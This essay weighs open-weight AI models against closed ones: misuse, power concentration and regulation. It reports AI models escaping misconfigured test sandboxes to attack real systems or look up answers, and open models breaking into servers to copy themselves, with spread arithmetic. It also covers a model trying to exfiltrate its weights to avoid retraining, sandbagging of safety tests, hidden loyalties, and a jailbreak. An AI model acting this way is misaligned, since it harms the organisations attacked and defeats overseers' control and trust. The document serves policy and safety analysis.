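Several incidents in 2026 fit antirez's prediction, though none came close to a takeover. Besides the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' computers during hacking tests. The same outside company built all four tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

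*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in the first three cases, one model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, a month before the model's release. Anthropic didn't discover it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed some of the tests. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

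In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentioned a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Kimi K3, an open model, did something similar but milder while the American startup Frontier Security was testing its hacking ability. The model probed its sandbox (the closed-off environment meant to contain it) and found that it could reach some outside websites. It looked up the answers on sites such as GitHub and attacked nothing, according to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026). Frontier Security's chief executive admitted that the sandbox had a flaw, but said K3's use of it showed that the model lacked guardrails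 that other advanced models have.

AISI, which makes the testing software, called Frontier Security's account of the flaw inaccurate and irresponsible, because users have to configure the software for their own needs. The company replied that it had used the default settings. Whoever was at fault, the comparison with other models is unfair to K3, because Claude models with their hacking safeguards switched off also escaped through a badly configured test and then broke into real systems.

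Closed models account for more of the known escapes, but as with cyberattacks, that may be partly because their developers have records to search. If a copy of K3 escaped from a small company's server, the public might never hear about it.

The known incidents undermine the idea that developers of closed models are watching them. Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, points out that the misbehaviour at OpenAI built up over months, and that the company didn't know about some of the hacks for weeks. He thinks competition leaves the laboratories too busy to watch their models properly, and he doubts that this will change. He concludes that the public needs open models close to the frontier. A reader of Interconnects objected that if someone published a model as strong as OpenAI's Astra, people would immediately run it with almost no sandboxing. Lambert replied that he has never thought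 the absolute frontier should be open.

### How open models could reduce the risk

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt thinks open models help mainly by enabling safety research outside the companies. Researchers who have the weights can fine-tune a model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and record its internal activations as it runs. With a closed model, they can do only what the developer permits.

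*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can copy themselves. Customers of a closed service never get the weights, so the researchers couldn't test whether Claude or GPT would copy itself. Instead, they had those models copy an open model, Alibaba's Qwen. Only the Qwen models could attempt the whole process with their own weights.

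Lambert wants more people outside the laboratories to use open models to study how frontier models behave after heavy training on practical tasks. He thinks the public is lucky that open models are only three to nine months behind the frontier. If they were several years behind, researchers would learn much less from experiments on them about the systems that people worry about.

The strongest objection is that safety researchers may not use the big open models much. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and found very little. Researchers were using much smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If researchers mostly use small models, most of the research benefit could come from small open models, which become dangerous later than large ones and are cheaper to train without risky biology data.

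Greenblatt replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter model, and that he expected research on large models to grow as the tools improved. He also conceded that further open releases might well make almost no difference. Size has since become a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as that model, and a group that studies its inner workings has to rent a large server for every experiment. Lambert is probably right that some questions need a model near the frontier, but research is a weaker reason to publish every frontier-sized model than to publish small ones.

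Companies could also give outside researchers better access to closed models, which Greenblatt says would make open weights much less valuable for safety. When METR worked at Anthropic, its staff saw data on unreleased models that no open model could have given them, but Anthropic decided how much of it they could publish. Researchers who download an open model can publish what they find without anyone's permission.

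Greenblatt also expects open models to make people more aware of what AI can do. Thousands of strangers can test a downloaded model, and some will try the worst requests they can think of. If the model is dangerous, people may find out while the damage is still survivable. A closed model might seem safe only because nobody has given it a bad enough instruction. The benefit of this wider testing is hard to measure, and the most alarming demonstrations in 2026 came from closed models. It also doesn't extend to a system that hides its intentions, which could hide them from the public as well as from a laboratory.

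### Would cheaper models slow the frontier?

Open models might also slow the leading companies by taking their customers. The policy writer Dean Ball raises this as an objection to open weights because he thinks they threaten the investment that pays for frontier research. For someone who fears an AI takeover, the same effect would be a benefit, and Greenblatt mentions it as one of his more speculative reasons.

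Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Ball's position is inconsistent. If frontier models are as valuable as he says, customers will keep paying for them, and free substitutes will pose little threat. If customers switch, they have decided that the best models aren't worth the extra price. This is persuasive against the claim that open weights will eliminate frontier investment. But open models might still reduce the leading companies' income by taking over cheap, routine work and leaving them with the customers who need the best models.

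METR estimates that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while open models were getting stronger, so there is no sign yet that they have slowed it. It might have gone even faster without that competition, but nobody can observe that. Lower profits could also push a company to release new models sooner or spend less on safety.

In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold proposes using this effect on purpose. He wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, on the day they release it. Models kept for internal use would be exempt. Such a law would probably make it less profitable to train frontier models for sale. But it would also reward companies for keeping their best models to themselves, and danielms thinks the danger is greatest when they do. The law would eliminate the capability lag for public models, so defenders would lose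 the time they now have to prepare, and companies might still avoid the slowdown.

### How open models could increase the risk

A laboratory that accidentally loses control of a model will presumably try to regain it, but someone who downloads a copy may not want to control it. Casper found that people had already published thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Someone could go further and train a model to deceive people or resist shutdown. In August, Lambert expected that attackers could train deliberately misaligned models in three to six months or more. He thought it would take longer than most people expected, because nearly all the strong public models and training data encourage good behaviour and attackers would struggle to get enough chips.

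Publishing a model can also give away research. Greenblatt thinks a release is harmful if it helps outsiders work out important advances that rivals don't yet have. Outsiders can read a model's architecture from the published files, and its answers may provide clues about its training data. Rivals could then build stronger systems, which would shorten any lead and make any slowdown harder. He didn't consider this decisive in 2025, because most AI companies leaked their methods anyway.

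According to Astral Codex Ten, some people in 2016 opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open for a similar reason. They expected AI to consist of clever algorithms, so anyone who obtained one could run a frontier laboratory. But a lead in AI also depends on computing power, so published methods mostly help organisations that already have a lot of chips.

Closed models can leak as well. Antirez considers this the larger danger, because a model is only a few terabytes of data and one person with access could release it before anyone had finished testing it. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) cites a break-in at OpenAI in July, when the security startup Hacktron took over two employees' accounts. Taking over an account is much easier than stealing a whole model unnoticed, but the break-in is still a reason to doubt the lab's security. If a leak is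 fairly likely anyway, publishing a model adds less risk.

### Copies that nobody can shut down

Open weights could make loss of control much worse if a model learned to survive by itself. In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, which Air and colleagues summarise as AI agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown. Switching off one data centre would not end the problem, because defenders would have to find and disable every copy.

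A person might start this deliberately, or an agent might start it on its own initiative. In either case the agent would need to do several things:

| What the agent needs | How open weights affect it | What Air and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Its own weights | Anyone can download them, so it doesn't have to steal them | In some runs, the model downloaded the weights from Hugging Face |
| A computer with suitable chips | No direct effect | Models took over easy targets, but the researchers chose the targets |
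| A working copy on that computer | Software for running open models is free | The best open model succeeded in a third of the runs it didn't refuse |
| Money or further break-ins to keep growing | No direct effect | Not tested beyond a short chain of prepared computers |
| A way to avoid shutdown | No developer can cut it off | Not tested against defenders |

In May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, broke into a test server and set up a working copy of itself in 16 of the 48 runs (33%) in which it didn't refuse. The other three open models succeeded in 0%, 13% and 19% of such runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it was copying Qwen rather than itself. Opus 4, a year-old predecessor, had succeeded in 6%, so open models may improve quickly too. In one demonstration, copies of Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more computers on different continents in under three hours, with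 no human help after the first instruction.

The targets were much easier to attack than real ones. Each had a simple planted flaw, no defences, and a password that a real website would rarely expose. The researchers also told the model which computer to attack. Few servers on the internet have the chips the model needs, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main difficulty outside the laboratory.

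Whether such a population grows depends on two numbers. If each copy makes a attempts to spread before someone shuts it down, and each attempt has a chance q of success, one copy produces on average

a × q

new copies. The population grows if this is more than 1 and dies out otherwise. At the 33% success rate from the test, four attempts per copy would be enough. Air and colleagues report that a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days before an organisation detects an intrusion. Ten days leave time for 240 one-hour attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would make the population grow.

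That calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that suitable targets are readily available and that failed attempts don't attract attention. Owners might also notice sooner than they would in an ordinary break-in, because their expensive chips would suddenly be busy. Still, if enough suitable machines exist, the number of copies can grow even if the model isn't very good at breaking into them.

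Model size also affects the risk. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one powerful chip, so more machines can run it, but it is much worse at hacking than the largest open models. Kimi K3 needs a whole server of such chips, so its copies could run in fewer places and would be easier to notice. The danger would rise sharply if a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware could hack as well as K3.

It is also unclear why a model would do this unprompted. By the end of 2025, success rates in AISI's tests of replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, but AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts. Researchers have provoked something close to one by training Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials. With an open model, however, a person can supply the motive just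 by telling it to copy itself and letting the copies go.

A population of rogue AI copies would not necessarily lead to a takeover. The copies would run on stolen or rented computers, while the leading companies would have the best models and far more chips, so the copies would probably fall further behind every month. They would be most dangerous if the world needed to slow AI development. A government can order a company to stop, but copies with no owner would ignore the order, and some might keep trying to improve themselves.

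### Greenblatt's thresholds

Greenblatt thinks open release probably does more good than harm at lower levels of ability, but he expects it to become harmful once a model can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can replicate and adapt by itself. Algorithmic progress means better methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. A company with a model that sped this up would gain an advantage over its rivals. If it published the weights, every laboratory with enough chips could speed up too, leaving less time to solve the problem of control.

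Closed models may have crossed the research threshold already. If AI caused 80% of the increase in METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would account for about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times.

With METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, the result is about 1.3. Both figures measure how fast Anthropic's models improve on certain tasks, not algorithmic progress, so the comparison with Greenblatt's 1.5 is only approximate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

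Open models probably hadn't reached that level by December 2026. If they trail closed models in research by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, an open model would match Opus 5.5 between about late January and late April 2027. The research lag could well be longer, and danielms thinks it is growing. An open model that matched Opus 5.5 wouldn't give its users the same speed-up, because Anthropic has far more chips for running experiments. But a well-funded rival could get much of the benefit, so this threshold may be only months away.

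The replication threshold is harder to judge because Greenblatt doesn't say how robust the replication has to be. If a model only has to copy itself between undefended computers, small open models could already do that in May. If it has to find its own targets, cover its own costs and survive while people try to remove it, no published test comes close to showing that a model can. The second reading fits Greenblatt's concern better because he is worried about systems that adapt to obstacles. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are much better at hacking than the Qwen models in the study, so the results from May may be a poor guide to what those stronger models could do.

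Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer affects release decisions, and that Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's argument would therefore need someone other than these companies to test open models for replication.

Another commenter on his essay argued that testing may not be enough, because a capable model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests (researchers call this sandbagging). The developer would then publish the model, believing it was below the threshold, and copies could spread.

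### The break-even sum

Greenblatt's comparison can be put into numbers. Suppose that publishing strong models costs 100,000 expected lives a year, as he estimates, and that an AI takeover would kill all eight billion people. The release saves as many lives as it costs if it lowers the chance of that takeover by

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125,

which is 0.00125 percentage points, or one chance in 80,000. This is the reduction needed for each year of extra deaths. If the models stayed dangerous for three years before defences improved, the cut would have to be three times as large.

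Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and thinks AI may kill 20% of humanity in expectation. For someone who shares those estimates, 0.00125 points is a tiny fraction of the danger. It is a much larger fraction for someone who is less worried:

| Estimated chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk the release must remove for each year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 part in 16,000 |
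| 1% | 1 part in 800 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 80 |
| 0.01% | 1 part in 8 |

So people who are very afraid of an AI takeover have the most reason to accept the deaths that open models may cause. People who dismiss that fear would have to justify those deaths by the ordinary benefits of openness, which Greenblatt doubts are large enough.

The required reduction is so small that it looks easy to achieve, but an equally small increase would double the cost. The answer therefore depends on whether open models lower or raise the risk. Suppose a release changes the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points in one direction or the other, and someone is confident to degree q that the change is a reduction. The expected reduction is

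0.01 × (2q − 1) percentage points.

This exceeds 0.00125 only if q is above 56.25%. Someone who is 60% confident should expect the release to save 160,000 lives, more than the 100,000 deaths it causes. At 55% confidence, the expected saving is only 80,000 lives, so the release does more harm than good.

Few people could claim to know whether they are above or below 56%. The research benefit may be small if hardly anyone studies the largest models, and the investment effect is speculative. But rogue replication seems to need more ability than open models have shown. So openness plausibly has a slight advantage for models like those of 2026, though the balance would probably reverse at Greenblatt's thresholds. Counting future generations doesn't help decide the question, because it makes reducing extinction risk more valuable and increasing it worse by the same proportion.

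Greenblatt's practical advice is more cautious than his arithmetic alone would suggest. He calls open release at this level "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and won't campaign for it. He also advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against it, since they would be fighting hard against something that probably helps them. He would rather they pressed companies to test their models properly and keep their safety promises. He guesses that large companies and governments will lose interest in publishing weights once models cross his capability thresholds.

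## Does keeping models closed create dangers of its own?

If large companies and governments stop publishing weights once models cross those thresholds, the strongest AI will stay with the few organisations that can train it, and out of reach of most terrorists. But the people who run those organisations, or who can give them orders, might use it to take power for themselves. If nobody could ever remove them, humanity's future would be permanently worse even though everyone survived. The calculation that weighed pandemic deaths against the chance of an AI takeover did not include this danger.

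### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

If a plot needs n people, and each independently has a probability r of refusing, the chance that they all go along with it is

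(1 − r)^n.

If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, a plot that needs a thousand people has about a 0.004% chance of meeting no refusal, and one that needs ten has about a 90% chance. Real soldiers' decisions aren't independent, since they often obey because they see others obeying. This is partly why coups with thousands of participants sometimes succeed. Still, a plot that needs fewer people leaves fewer chances for someone to stop it by refusing.

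Davidson and colleagues describe three routes, and publishing weights affects each one differently:

| Route to power | Who might use it | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that openly obey one leader replace soldiers and officials | A head of government | May help the leader, who can retrain a downloaded model to obey |
| Somebody trains a hidden loyalty into a model that others then rely on | A company executive or a skilled insider | Lets outsiders search for the loyalty, though they may not find it |
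| A small group keeps a far stronger model to itself | A company, or a government that controls one | Gives others a similar model some months later |

Power gained this way could last, because AI soldiers wouldn't grow old or sympathise with protesters. But nobody has yet tried to take over a state with AI, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

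The first route is awkward for supporters of open weights, because a company can refuse to let an army use its closed model for some purposes but can't refuse anyone once it has published the weights. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* mentions the worry that the US Department of War could take an open model and use it as it liked. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) calls open models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, but authoritarian governments can download them too.

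### Owning an AI or renting one

Elizabeth Seger thinks the clearest case for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, which is a concern about society as a whole. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a related point about individuals. If AI becomes central to life, he writes, open weights could be the difference between being "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Unlike serfs, who worked a lord's land on the lord's terms, yeomen farmed their own. Alexander thinks there are ways to stay free without open weights, but fewer and harder ones.

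A company that rents out access to a closed model can switch customers to a different model without telling them, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Requests that touched on hacking, biology or chemistry went to an older model, and the service notified the user. The service also sent requests that looked like attempts at distillation to the older model, but without notifying anyone. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center.

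On 12 June Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak in Fable. The government responded with the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos for all users. The Stimson Center suspects politics may have played a part, since the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have changed or withdrawn a model that people were running on their own machines.

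During that earlier clash, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The policy writer Dean Ball told Interconnects that officials had threatened to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company. Taken literally, the threat would have stopped Nvidia from selling it chips and Amazon from renting it computers, though Ball says the government has no such power. He also says officials abroad fear that an American president could get angry with, say, Brazil and switch off public services that depend on American models.

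Ball calls open weights "the insurance policy" against this kind of control, though he has also warned that they threaten investment in frontier research. The two views are compatible, since open weights can be worth having as a safeguard even if they reduce that investment.

Businesses already depend on few AI suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88% of the AI that American enterprises use in production through APIs, which connect their software to an outside service. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage shares. If the three providers split the 88% equally, their shares would give 3 × 29.33² ≈ 2,581, and an unequal split would give more. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

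An employee of Reflection, which sells open-weight AI, wrote the Forum article. The 88% figure also excludes models that companies run for themselves, so it probably overstates the share of their AI that they rent.

### The industry letter and its signatories

The letter that Microsoft organised in July 2026 makes this case on behalf of business. Its signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. They also argue that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being locked into one supplier.

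On security, the signatories argue that defenders need strong models and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure" that could break in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to provide computing power to startups and researchers and to avoid premature restrictions. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

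Many signatories would profit from getting what they ask for. Artzi, the Cornell professor with a second job at Google DeepMind, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models but no company is strong enough to design its own chips. CoreWeave and Together AI rent out the computers that open models run on. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Artzi says that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company proposed a settlement in which OpenAI would give $100 million in what looks like a gift to the platform's users. DoorDash uses open models without paying their developers.

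Companies that sell closed models have a motive to oppose open ones. Artzi thinks open models undermine the very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic didn't sign. OpenAI did, but it keeps its strongest models closed, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will publish. Artzi suspects that some companies signed for publicity. He admits that academics like him have an interest too, because their research depends on open models.

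Both sides have money at stake, so their motives don't help much in deciding who is right. June's events support the claim about customer control. The claim that open weights keep power from concentrating is more doubtful.

### Do open weights spread power?

Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal thinks supporters of open AI have borrowed the good reputation of open-source software. Whittaker (2026) accepts that open-source software arguably decentralised power, but calls the same claim about AI "narrative arbitrage". An earlier paper she wrote with David Widder and Sarah West, summarised in The Living Library's *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*, found that openness alone leaves power in AI concentrated, and that talk of openness often makes the concentration worse.

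Part of the reason is that a model does nothing until somebody runs it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) says this requires resources including computing power, further training and oversight, and that only a few organisations can currently supply them all. In the same conversation with Ball, Nathan Lambert guessed that running an open model with two trillion parameters might take 80 servers and $100,000 a day.

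That guess was far too high for a single user. Hyperstack ran the larger Kimi K3 on 32 chips for about $1,500 a day. But a company with 320,000 similar chips could run 10,000 copies of that set-up, so it could do far more with the same weights than a firm that could afford only one. This difference matters more for a coup, which would need a great deal of AI labour at once, than for a clinic that only wants to keep its patients' records private.

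The money from AI hasn't spread much either. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* cites a Mozilla report for the estimate that open models do about a third of the work and receive 4% of the money. If so, closed models earn

(96 ÷ 67) ÷ (4 ÷ 33) ≈ 12

times as much for the same amount of work. That is very good for customers. But developers of closed models still collect most of the income that could pay for the next generation, so competition on price hasn't yet taken away their lead.

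The strongest models also remain private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four best models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it omits those that companies haven't released. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never released, and a group planning a coup would presumably use such a model too. Open weights can shorten the time before a private model has an open rival, but they can't help during that time.

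Seger's own work suggests a narrower claim. In an interview with Filan (2023), she distinguished four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing the decisions about it. Publishing weights clearly helps with the first two. It may also spread profits by making a monopoly harder to keep, but it doesn't give anyone a say in what a laboratory builds next. Seger said the aims can conflict, because a democratic process might decide that a model is too dangerous to publish.

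### Dependence on a few Chinese developers

The supply of open models is itself concentrated. The timeline of important releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists four for 2023, all from Meta and the French company Mistral, and four for 2026, up to October, all from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu (better known as Z.ai). There are American alternatives, such as Reflection's Beam and Amazon's Ergo, but at release Ergo was over three months further behind the closed frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

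In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into this dependence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures from the companies they examined. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, and estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

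In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare this with Huawei. American telephone companies bought Huawei's cheap equipment despite an official warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove because anyone can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from.

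The comparison is only partly right. Airbnb and DoorDash run the models on American servers and have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so Beijing can't switch off those copies or cut the companies off for not paying. But it does have influence over the next version. The chairmen note that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricted access, American companies could keep the models they have but would fall further behind unless they switched. Switching to Ergo would set them back a few months, which is unpleasant but would give Beijing little power over them.

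A hidden loyalty would be worse, because it would open the second route to a coup, with a foreign government behind it. The investigation found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. The Washington research centre CNAS (2026) adds that dependence on Chinese models can spread Chinese ideology and security flaws "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Closed American models could hide similar problems, and outsiders have less chance of finding them.

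The foreword also reports an exception to the general pattern that major attacks haven't been traced to open models. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the attacker may have used the company's own service, in which case publishing the weights might have made no difference.

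American companies partly created U.S. businesses' dependence on Chinese models by keeping their own best models closed. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China, says investigators asked whether businesses have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. They concluded that no American open model yet offered the price and performance the market wanted, and their recommendations include a national effort to build one, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). So even politicians who are very worried about Chinese open models want more American ones.

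### Ways to share power without publishing everything

Other measures could share some of the power that comes with a strong model. What they share varies, and most of them leave somebody able to take it back:

| Measure | What outsiders get | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access for defenders | Use of a strong closed model | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
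| Access for outside assessors | Evidence about unreleased models | The developer, unless a law or contract protects the access |
| A publicly funded model | Use of a model that no company owns | The public body, unless it publishes the weights |
| Publishing only models that pass a risk assessment | Full use of those models | Nobody |
| Full release | Full use of every model | Nobody |

Vetted access best meets the immediate need for security, and the Stimson Center grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic chose who could use the model. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help, and it got access to OpenAI's scheme only after it had been attacked. A body independent of the developer could choose the defenders and give them access before an attack, though the developer or its government could still switch the model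 off.

Public models would give people an alternative that no company controls. According to Mozilla, a Swiss consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. But public models are expensive to develop. Konwinski (2026) calls for a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which signed the industry letter. Lambert told Ball, while working at the nonprofit Ai2, that budgets of around $100 million could train decent models there but that its work was falling behind the frontier.

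Pension funds and governments could together pay for something much larger. Ball says Yann LeCun expects a global consortium to do this, but Ball thinks it would probably be bad for the world. Such a consortium would become another powerful owner if it kept its weights private, and publishing them would carry the same misuse risks as any open model of equal strength.

Özcan and colleagues propose basing each model's degree of openness on evidence of how dangerous it is. Seger takes a similar position. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, she said that publishing is a net benefit in the vast majority of cases, but that somebody may one day build a system that nobody should be able to download. This approach would preserve most of the benefits that small businesses and researchers get from open models. It does least to address the third route to a coup, because the models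 that stay closed are the ones a small group would most want for itself.

For those models, Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent organisations access, so that no group has the capability alone. They also want developers to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties and to train models to refuse to help with a coup. These safeguards suit closed models better, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside checks are possible but depend heavily on what the company lets the assessors publish.

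Governments could require such checks, but that would give more power to a head of government, the person best placed to use the first route. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislatures to have their own technical experts, so that the executive isn't the only part of government that can see what the laboratories are doing.

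## Which limits can still work when capable models are already public?

A government can't recall a model that people have downloaded, but it can still regulate unpublished models, the training of stronger ones, or the software and materials that an attack would depend on.

| What the limit acts on | Examples | Do existing open models defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already released | Bans on using Chinese models | Yes, for anyone willing to break the law, though a ban can keep a model out of government offices |
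| Future open releases | Mandatory testing, delays | Only for abilities that a public model already has |
| Training at the frontier | Chip controls, limits on distillation, a halt | Mostly not, because a download doesn't come with the chips to train a stronger model |
| Society's defences | Faster software repairs, DNA screening, vaccine research | No, because they work the same way whichever model an attacker uses |

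A government can also restrict a closed model that is already on sale, as the United States tried in June 2026. This works until someone publishes an open model of similar ability.

### The June order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

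Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers the next day and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access to Fable began returning on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

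GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese model that anyone could download four days after the order began, was no substitute for Mythos. In AISI's hacking tests, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The open model that AISI eventually found comparable to Mythos 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 145 days after the order. A longer restriction could have withheld capabilities that open models lacked for much of that time.

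The evidence behind the order looks thin, though. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and says other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented application of export-control law, which normally governs transfers of technology, to the use of a model.

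As the order ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Testing before release is useful for any model its developer still controls. A jailbreak scale does little for open-weight models, because someone who can retrain a model doesn't need to jailbreak it.

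### Bans on using Chinese models

In July, the Trump administration also considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

In his statement for Anthropic that month, Dario Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using these models would miss the people he worries about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He is right about that, because a ban would mostly take the models away from people who obey it, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at their company.

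A narrower ban makes more sense if the aim is to protect the user. A government that fears hidden loyalties in a Chinese model can keep it out of its ministries and power stations, and copies elsewhere don't undo that. According to Truth on the Market, the more plausible case against Chinese open models is about trade. It quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". That concern may or may not justify trade measures, but it is unrelated to the risk of human extinction.

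Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make developing safer open models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. These models would benefit honest users, but an attacker could still choose whichever public model had the weakest safeguards.

### Testing before release

To address misuse, Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks people should use test results to judge whether an open model is too risky, rather than assume the answer in advance.

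Testing can still catch a more dangerous successor to GLM-5.3 while its developer has the only copy, though it can't make GLM-5.3 itself private again. Testers should remove an open model's refusals and fine-tune it for harmful work, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because strangers will do the same. They can reasonably leave a closed model's filters on, so an open model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes.

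This is why some people think the proposal amounts to a ban. In a headline that begins *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes those models good. That is exaggerated, but Amodei doesn't say in his statement what should happen to a model that fails. Anthropic had said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law. Together, the two positions imply that some open models should never be released.

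In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noticed the same omission. Amodei praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander writes that the industry at the time expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

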